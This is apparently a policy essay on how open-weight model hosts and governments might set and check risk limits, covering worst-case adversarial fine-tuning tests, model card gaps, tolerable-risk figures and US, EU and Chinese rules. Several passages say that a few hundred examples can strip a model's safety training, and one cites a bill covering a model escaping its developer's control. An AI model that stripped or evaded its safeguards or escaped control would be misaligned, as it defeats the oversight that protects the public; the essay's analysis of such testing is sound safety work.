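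Some developers may test more than they publish, but a host can act only on results it can see. If a standard required worst-case evidence starting tomorrow, hosts would have to refuse almost every leading open-weight model or exempt them all. A realistic standard therefore needs a transition period. It should also exempt most models from the full test, because matching the budget of OpenAI's hypothetical adversary would cost at least $1 million per model.

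A proportional evaluation fits the burden of a test to the information it provides. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes an iterative approach in which evaluators start with light tests and move to more demanding ones, such as longer and more realistic tasks, when the early results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. They stop when they are confident enough in their estimate. How to weigh the value of that information against the burden is an open problem, so a standard setter would have to use judgement to set the steps.

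Tse and colleagues propose basing safety checks on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those level with them would get standardised tests, and those well below them would need only simplified checks. This is sensible, but someone has to measure a model's general ability before deciding which checks it needs. For most uploads, an automatic benchmark that takes little compute should be enough.

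They also link results to actions, with three risk zones:

- **Green:** the developer releases the weights fully, with basic documentation.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages or to approved users.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people gained access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The zones would give hosts a common set of actions, but not a common way to decide which zone a model belongs in. Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by "holistic judgment", taking into account how well a society could absorb the harm. The same model could then be acceptable in one country and not in another, and a host that serves both would have to choose which country's judgment to follow.

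### When an earlier result stops counting

A standard that tests models only as released would require a host to run a new test for every derivative. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training, and nobody has to evaluate the result before use.

Worst-case testing makes it much easier for a host to assess modified versions of a model. If a laboratory has spent $1 million trying to make a model dangerous and failed, a hobbyist who only removes its refusals is unlikely to succeed, so the host could apply the original's pass to the hobbyist's version. Hosts could clear thousands of copies and compressed versions this way without testing each one.

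A standard must say how much a model can change before it no longer inherits the original's safety test results. METR notes that OpenAI's study did not cover an actor with more resources than the adversary it assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and released the result. Merging a model with a more capable one could also produce abilities that neither developer tested. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later stages of training, architecture, tool use or method of release. Their advice is for developers, who know when they have made such changes. A host has to rely on the uploader's account or compare the files itself, so a standard for hosts should define "material" by something a host can check, such as the amount of extra training an uploader declares.

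A standard should also specify how closely the tested file must match the uploaded one. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss, which it considered similar in ability to the version it released. The difference was probably harmless, but if a standard had required identical files, a host would have had to reject the most thorough evidence it is likely to see.

### The documentation that hosts receive

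Most hosts would have to start with the model card, the page where an uploader describes a model. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

The 75.2% figure makes the cards look more useful than they are. The researchers searched for safety content by keyword, and many of the passages they found were general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content". The cards often did not explain what the developer had tested or under what conditions the safeguards failed. A host could not compare such a warning with any limit. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the same pattern in a smaller sample of 100 cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture and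 performance measures, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

Coverage is far worse among less popular models. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, studied 456,545 usable models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024. Only 15.9% had documentation of any evaluation, and 2.2% had documentation of risks. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked for structured information on about 97,900 models and found a safety risk assessment for 9.76%. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests its software missed much of the information written in ordinary prose. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, and the difference between 2.2% and 9.76% is not evidence of improvement. Still, a host processing cards automatically would have the same difficulty extracting information from prose.

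Competition does not seem to fix this, apparently because developers gain little from disclosing weaknesses. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed 32,000 model cards, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads, so developers have some reason to write one. But Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its card covered safety and other governance topics. Chakraborti and colleagues found that among 789 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the better performers were less likely to have their risks documented.

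Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would record which earlier models and data shaped a model, and how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. The record of earlier models would help with retesting, because a host cannot apply a parent model's result to a derivative without knowing which model is the parent. They concede that developers have an incentive to report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosts. For a limit like the one in the invented rule, the card would also have to give the version of the test, the adversary's budget, the score and a digital fingerprint of the file. Hosts could require those four entries, and reject a card that left them blank, without testing anything themselves.

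### Why hosts with the same limit still disagree

Tests make mistakes even with complete evidence. Suppose people upload 10,000 models, and 50 of them exceed the limit. A fairly good test might flag 90% of those 50 and wrongly flag 2% of the rest.

| | Exceed the limit | Within the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

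Only 45 of the 244 flagged models (18%) exceed the limit. The test wrongly flags a small fraction of harmless models, but there are so many harmless models that they make up most of those flagged. A host that automatically removed every flagged model would remove more than four harmless models for each dangerous one.

A good scope rule would help a lot. Suppose it excluded 9,000 of the harmless models, perhaps because they were too small to pose the danger, and none of the 50 dangerous ones. The test would then wrongly flag only 19 models, and 70% of its flags would be correct.

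Suppose two hosts each run the test on all 10,000 models, and their errors are independent. They disagree about a dangerous model when one catches it and the other misses it. The chance of that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, which gives 9 of the 50. For a harmless model, the chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%, which gives about 390 of the 9,950. The hosts therefore disagree about roughly 399 models, even though they use the same limit and the same test.

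In practice, two hosts using identical questions would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would disagree less often than if their errors were fully independent. But hosts that chose their own fine-tuning methods would also disagree for reasons other than chance.

Separate testing favours a persistent uploader, who needs only one host to make a mistake. With two hosts, between nine and ten of the 50 dangerous models would be available from at least one host. With ten hosts, about 33 would be.

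If the hosts shared a single test result, they would no longer disagree, and only five dangerous models would get through, however many hosts there were. But every host would then distribute those five and reject the 199 harmless models that the test wrongly flagged. When two hosts test separately, only about four harmless models fail at both. An uploader whose model fails a shared test has no other host to turn to, so a standard that relies on shared results should entitle them to a more thorough second test. The hosts would have to run this second test on at most 244 of the 10,000 models.

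## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen

Hosts that use the same test result still need a limit to compare it with. Researchers can use the result to estimate how much harm a release might cause, but they can't determine from that estimate how much harm is tolerable in exchange for having the model available.

### Probability times severity

In its simplest definition, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuously monitoring AI systems, similarly treats AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. A 1 in 100 chance of 500 deaths therefore counts as five expected deaths.

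Suppose hosts agree to refuse any model that adds more than 10 expected deaths a year. They also agree that a certain model raises the annual chance of a successful biological attack by 1 in 10,000. One expert thinks such an attack would kill 1,000 people, which gives 0.1 expected deaths a year, so the hosts should carry the model. Another thinks it would kill a million, which gives 100 expected deaths a year, so the hosts should refuse the model.

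Both estimates are reasonable because the death toll depends on the pathogen, the place and the speed of the response. More research might bring the experts closer to agreement, but it would not show that the limit should be 10 deaths rather than 1 or 50.

Multiplying probability by harm also treats one disaster that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 separate accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators consider the disaster worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000 per year. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million per year.

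### Fixed limits in other industries

Several industries have numerical limits of this kind. The figures below come from the review by Koessler and colleagues.

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No separate figure |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
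| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

The UK nuclear figures follow the tolerability framework of the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator. If the risk is above the upper limit, an operator may not run the plant, however much it would cost to reduce the risk. If the risk is below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce it further. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

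The Swiss limit for acceptable risk is 100,000 times stricter than the British one for an accident with the same death toll. The limits cover different activities, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Others looked at risks people already accept, such as driving. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but the popularity of that limit is weak evidence that it is right if they copied it from one another.

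A fixed limit needs a unit, such as a flight-hour, and nobody has settled on one for AI models. If each model were allowed a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing someone, Hugging Face's 3 million models could together cause three expected deaths a year. US regulators faced a smaller version of this problem with rocket launches. They used to limit each of three dangers, such as falling debris, to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined.

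A fixed limit also needs a reliable estimate of the risk. Aircraft engineers have decades of records on failed parts, but there have been few serious AI incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about who might attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert reviewers, and then estimates how much the models add. This method should work better for common cybercrime than for biological attacks, which have few precedents.

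A strict limit also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily influence the overall estimate.

### Weighing harms against benefits

A standard setter could instead compare what society gains from a model with the harm it might do. Few regulators have done this systematically, but shipping regulators have. They took aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, and calculated how much benefit it produces for each expected death. They then applied the same ratio to ships.

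They measured the benefit by company revenue. That measure would work badly for AI, and worst for open-weight models, because developers give them away. For example, a developer may earn nothing from a model that a clinic adapts to a neglected language.

Adding up benefits and harms can also be unfair. The people who enjoy an image editor are mostly not the people strangers use it to make fake nude images of, and a simple total would let enough satisfied users outweigh any number of victims. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) reject this kind of trade for the worst harms and say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, think a regulator should always consider benefits when it chooses an upper limit, though it may ignore them when it applies the limit. This seems right,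 since even a ban on intolerable risks requires someone to decide which risks are intolerable, and a society that expected no benefit from AI would have no reason to accept any risk from it.

### Marginal risk and the problem of many small increases

Hosts can estimate how much risk a release adds instead of estimating the total risk. The added risk is generally easier to measure, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

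Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
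6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing risk and found six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk of misuse.

The method gave different results for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They made that judgement in early 2024, long before open-weight models could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. They found clear harm from the use of open models to make sexual images without consent, because the models let people without technical skill produce images of a specific person, which had been much harder with Photoshop.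 They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but that a crackdown on models tailored to making such images was feasible and warranted.

Whether a model's risk seems acceptable depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare its new model with the world before modern AI, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. GovAI points out that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

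If the baseline moves with each release, small increases can add up. Suppose the annual chance of a serious attack is 1%, and a standard lets each release raise the current level by at most 0.1 percentage points. If twenty releases each raise it by 0.09 points, all of them pass, and the annual chance reaches 2.8%. If the standard had kept the original 1% as its baseline, the second release would have failed.

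Bengio and colleagues warn about this gradual rise in accepted risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to boiling a frog slowly. Raman and colleagues think the danger is greatest for open weights. A company can withdraw a closed model, but every open model permanently raises the baseline for the next. A host should therefore hesitate to carry an open model just because a closed one can already do the same things, since the closed model may be gone next year.

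Judging by marginal risk can also excuse almost anyone when the total risk is very high. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the post *marginal risk is bs*, uses the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the first two developers together create a 96% chance of one. The third raises it to 99.2%, and could say that it added only 3.2 percentage points.

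If each host counted copies on other sites as part of the baseline risk, each would conclude that listing a dangerous model added no risk, and they would all list it. A common standard should therefore exclude other hosts' copies of the same model from the baseline.

Defenders of marginal risk can answer part of the objection well. A twentieth model that only matches the nineteenth adds almost no risk, because attackers can already use the nineteenth. Refusing it would deprive honest users of a model without preventing an attack. Defences also improve, so an increase in risk this year may disappear by next year. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, so a strict rule could prevent very little harm.

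But this reply only covers models that add no risk, and in the example every release added a little. A better rule would cap the total increase in risk from a fixed date. Once releases had reached the cap, hosts could still carry models that matched existing ones but would refuse any that added more risk. However, early developers would use up the allowance before later ones could benefit from it, and nobody can currently measure an increase as small as 0.09 points.

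### Capability thresholds

Risk is hard to estimate, and testers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably, so most leading developers set capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. They decide in advance that a model with a certain level of ability needs stronger safeguards or should not be released. Capability is an imperfect substitute for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society is prepared.

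Koessler and colleagues recommend working backwards from a risk limit to a capability threshold. If the limit is the earlier 10 expected deaths a year, and everyone agrees that an attack would kill 100,000 people, a model may raise the annual chance of an attack by at most 1 in 10,000. If 50 groups a year seriously attempt an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 500,000.

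The last step is to find the test score at which a model would provide that much help. No experiment could measure such a small change directly, because it would need millions of volunteers. Testers instead measure simpler skills, such as correcting laboratory instructions, and experts judge how far those skills would help a real attacker. Because this is the weakest part of the calculation, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to help set capability thresholds but not fully determine them, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

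A company can also skip the calculation and choose a score directly. This is quicker, but outsiders can't tell how much risk the company has accepted, and the company may not know either. It could accept ten times as many expected deaths from hacking as from biological threats without noticing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

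### The case for stricter limits on open weights

Raman and colleagues, working with the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for eight kinds of harm. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, they would call a model intolerable if it were "substantially more useful" to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. They want a margin of safety below the dangerous level, especially for open weights, and suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert.

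OpenAI released gpt-oss even though a fine-tuned version of the model had beaten experts on a written test about biological threats. A host that applied the halfway rule to that test would have refused to distribute the model.

The halfway rule is still too vague for hosts to apply consistently. If experts score 54% on a test and beginners score 30%, "halfway" could mean 42%, the midpoint between the two scores, or 27%, half of the experts' score. A model that scores 35% would pass under one reading and fail under the other.

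The framework that Tse and colleagues published for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 also argues for lower thresholds for open weights. It considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from malicious users to careless operators.
- **Enabling capability:** the dangerous things the model can do, including after a capable user has fine-tuned it.
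- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm, for example because companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same judgement determines whether the model is in the green, yellow or red zone. A model is green only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. It is yellow if the risk is tolerable only when both developers and hosts take precautions, and red if it crosses a red line, for instance in biology or hacking. If a model is found to be red after its release, society can rely only on its other defences.

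They argue for strictness because an open release reaches every kind of user at once, and the developer cannot monitor those users or cut them off. An ability that is safe behind a company's own filters may therefore be too dangerous in an open-weight model. The argument is convincing, and Z.AI endorsed it even though it releases open-weight models itself.

Open weights also strengthen defenders, who can adapt a model and run it on their own systems. Tse and colleagues accept this, but say that it reduces the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. A standard setter that applies a lower risk threshold to open weights could also count the same danger twice. If testers have already removed a model's safeguards and trained it to do harm, the score includes much of the extra danger of open weights. The lower threshold should then reflect only what the test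 leaves out, mainly that open models are not monitored and cannot be recalled.

### Who may choose the level

Elected authorities have the most obvious claim to choose the acceptable level of risk. A biological attack would kill people who never downloaded a model or agreed to a host's terms, and voters can at least remove a government that exposes them to too much danger. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set this level, and better incentives because companies do not bear most of the harm. Regulators can also consult the public before setting the limit, as US nuclear regulators did.

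However, a country's voters can only authorise risks to themselves. If the US Congress chose a limit for American hosts, it would also decide what people in Kenya could download and what dangers they would face, although Kenyans cannot vote in US elections. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. And some hosts, such as ModelScope, operate under governments that voters cannot remove.

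Technical experts could choose an acceptable level of risk more quickly and would understand what they were choosing. They could also measure different dangers in the same units, so that a standard did not allow far more deaths from one than from another. But their knowledge does not entitle them to decide how much danger other people should live with.

Experts are hard to keep out of that decision entirely, because some value judgements look technical. Suppose the limit is a five-point improvement in beginners' performance, and a trial finds a four-point improvement, with a margin of error from one to seven. The model passes if the standard uses the average but fails if it uses the upper end of that range. Raman and colleagues mention both methods as options. Whoever sets the limit should also choose the method, because it determines whether the public or the developer bears the risk that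 the estimate is wrong.

Private parties currently choose the acceptable level of risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set their own risk-tolerance thresholds, and hosts do much the same when they write their rules. This arrangement has some merit, because a host owns its service, knows its users and can change a rule within days, while governments have been slow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. More than two years after Seoul, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had set out thresholds specific to open-weight models.

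A company that profits from distributing models has a reason to judge their risk acceptable, particularly once it has seen the test results. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies specify in advance how they will respond to each level of expected harm. This makes it harder to move the limit afterwards, though a company can still choose a lenient one at the start. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. Those experts did not want to leave the choice to developers, but they did not necessarily want governments to make it, since a third party could also be an independent private body.

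On balance, elected authorities have the best claim to set the maximum risk, even though their authority ends at their borders. Experts should estimate the risk, translate the maximum into test scores, and publish their assumptions. Hosts should remain free to set stricter limits. Standards would then be somewhat less consistent, because a cautious host would refuse models that others carry, but preventing this would require forcing companies to distribute models they consider dangerous.

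## Government limits on which models may be released

A government can apply a risk limit before a model reaches any host. If it forbids developers to release models that exceed the limit, the weights stay private and hosts have nothing to decide. Hosts also have no derivatives to assess, because nobody can fine-tune weights they never received. If a blocked model would have appeared on four hosts, with 3,000 derivatives on each, one government decision would replace 12,004 hosting decisions.

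Approvals would also help hosts. If government testers had tried and failed to make a model dangerous, hosts could carry it and most of its derivatives without running their own tests. A limit on developers could therefore settle most hosting decisions about biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. It would do little about tools that make fake nude images from photographs of people, because laws on the most advanced models do not cover small image models.

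The United States, the European Union and China have each adopted or proposed parts of such a system.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

Federal policy has so far favoured open weights. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, a 2024 government report recommended against restricting them, and an executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing for new models. Some members of Congress now want more control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

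| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody at federal level: it has no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The government, when it decides which releases to approve | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government, in binding safety standards | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary |

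MONITOR would be the easiest for a host to use, because the host could check whether a covered model had approval. Under SAFE, a host could presume that a lawfully released model met the government's standards. A host could infer much less under FRONTIER, because a model that the government had not blocked might have passed either a strict test or a lenient one.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison and the sponsors' announcement of SAFE (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) describe developers' duties but don't mention open weights or hosts, so it is unclear what a host should do with a model that its developer released unlawfully. The timing of a block also matters more for open weights, because an order issued after release cannot affect copies already downloaded. For these models, SAFE's tests before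 deployment would therefore protect the public better than its emergency powers.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

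These figures specify how severe the harm must be but not how probable, so it is unclear whether a model that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths would qualify. The word "imminent" also fits open weights poorly, since someone may download a model today and misuse it next year. A strict reading of the word could prevent the government from blocking almost any open release.

The three congressional proposals would let states keep stronger laws. FRONTIER's July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum instead. If California then blocked a model that the federal government allowed,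 a host would have to withhold it from everyone or try to identify Californians.

A single national limit would be more consistent. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state laws. Overriding them could weaken protection. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called FRONTIER's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

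None of the three proposals is law. FRONTIER and MONITOR will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Even if Congress passed SAFE at once, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

### The European Union's duties on developers

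The EU's AI Act already regulates developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These developers must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers have further duties if their model presents "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to present this risk, though its developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation if they have equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

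Open-source models get a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. OpenMined explains that such developers need not prepare the technical documentation or provide information to companies that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. They must all still follow the copyright rules and publish the training summary. The exemption ends once a model presents systemic risk.

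This exemption covers the kind of model that hosts carry, and it frees developers from documenting much of what a host would want to know. The Act's documentation goes mainly to regulators and business customers, but a developer who had to write it could easily share it with a host.

The Act does not set a numerical limit on risk. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter must define levels of risk, largely in terms of what a model can do, and explain which levels it considers acceptable. The developer must not proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

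The developer chooses the limit and the Commission reviews the choice. Two developers could choose different limits, release equally dangerous models and both argue that they had followed the Code. The EU sets no limit of its own that a host could check the models against.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order corrective measures and impose fines, including on companies outside the EU that offer models there. But the Act does not generally require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so an investigation that begins after an open release may come too late for that model.

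### China's filing and export rules

China controls public AI services more tightly than model weights. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. OpenMined notes that these rules apply equally to open and closed models because they cover public-facing services in China.

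On an ordinary reading, a company provides such a service if it uses a model's weights to run a chatbot for the Chinese public, but not if it only publishes the weights for people abroad to download. Filing therefore controls who may offer the model as a service in China, but does not give a foreign host a safety result it can use. Much of the authorities' concern is also about political content, and users abroad can often remove a model's censorship training fairly easily.

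Export controls that China drafted in October 2026 would affect foreign hosts more directly. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls would apply to 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already made public through open-source releases or scientific papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

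The exemption seems to protect models that are already public more than new ones. If a developer such as Z.AI trained a restricted model and wanted to publish it on Hugging Face, it might still need a licence, even if the procedure were simple. By refusing one, China's government could prevent foreign hosts from receiving the model. The government says that preventing misuse is one of its aims, but a government may also block exports to keep a technical advantage. A host therefore could not tell from the licensing decision alone whether the model was safe or dangerous.

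### Models that a limit would miss

Laws aimed at the most advanced models use a threshold to exclude the rest, and a dangerous model can fall below it. The Great American AI Act based its thresholds partly on revenue. It covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and required those with more than $500 million to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. The original FRONTIER Act also varied its duties by the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the act's sponsors as saying that it focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier.

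Rules that apply only to companies above a certain revenue spare small firms a heavy burden, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a free model is. A well-funded start-up could publish a powerful open-weight model before earning any revenue.

A trigger based on computing power is closer to what matters, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, developers could train an equally capable one in two years with 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate that model, but only if it knew the model was dangerous.

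Modified models are harder to cover. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, which would cost about $14 million on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. In its worst-case study, OpenAI assumed an adversary with at least $1 million, and $1 million would buy about 7% of that computing power. Someone could therefore spend a large sum making a model more dangerous without taking on a developer's duties.

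This gap matters less if the regulator uses worst-case tests, because it would then have considered such modifications before it allowed the release.

Laws that cover foreign developers may be hard to enforce. The EU can fine a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe, but it may struggle to collect the fine if the company has no European business. An American law that bound only American developers would leave out many of the most capable open-weight models, including Z.AI's. OpenMined reports that the Trump administration is considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The administration would probably need hosts' cooperation to keep those models from American users.

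A regulator also cannot fine an anonymous uploader, and someone who publishes stolen weights has already decided to break the law, but the host can at least delete the file.

A limit on developers works best when they are large, identifiable companies within the government's jurisdiction. Hosts would have fewer decisions to make about the most powerful original models, but they would still need a rule for everything else.

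### What government testers do now

Governments already have specialists who test models. The best known work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They study dangerous capabilities, test models before or after release, and publish some of their findings. AISI, for example, compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks.

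The UK government set up AISI in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator, so a bad test result does not by itself oblige anyone to withhold a model. Z.AI and Hugging Face could both keep distributing GLM-5.2 after reading AISI's findings about it. A host could agree to follow AISI's results, but AISI would have to publish a clear limit and test the exact file the host distributes.

CAISI's position is less clear. The June executive order created classified tests of leading models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review before release. Within weeks, according to OpenMined, the government had used the review to delay releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licensing scheme would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The government can therefore use reviews to delay a release in practice, without a law giving it that power.

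This kind of informal pressure works best on companies that need the government's goodwill. It may also have encouraged open-weight releases, which are the hardest to control. OpenMined cites reporting that some developers are moving towards open weights because the government cannot pressure anyone into switching an open model off.

Congress could formalize CAISI's role. The Great American AI Act would have established CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary to oversee evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SAFE would go much further by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight.

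Legal powers to restrict releases are of little use without enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to pass tests before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with releases. The paper suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

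Open-weight models come from more developers, but the number still looks manageable. RAND's review covered 37 families released over 16 months, or about 28 a year. Worst-case tests at $1 million each would cost about $28 million a year, plus salaries. A large country could afford to test them all even if there were three times as many relevant families, but it could not afford to test millions of derivatives.

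### Legal force, secret evidence and accountability

The main advantage of government is that it can force companies to comply. More than a dozen advocacy groups made this argument in a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards, because companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. Competition strengthens the argument, since a developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, and a host that refuses to distribute such a model may lose users to another host. A law that binds all developers and hosts removes much of this disadvantage.

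Governments also have information that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make a weapon and what obstacles they face, and testers with security clearance can check whether a model would help overcome them. But secret evidence makes decisions hard to challenge. If a regulator tells a developer only that its model failed a classified test, neither the developer nor a foreign host can judge whether the test was sound. The regulator could make its decisions easier to challenge by publishing the score limit and the model's score while keeping the questions secret, and by letting a judge with clearance examine the secret evidence.

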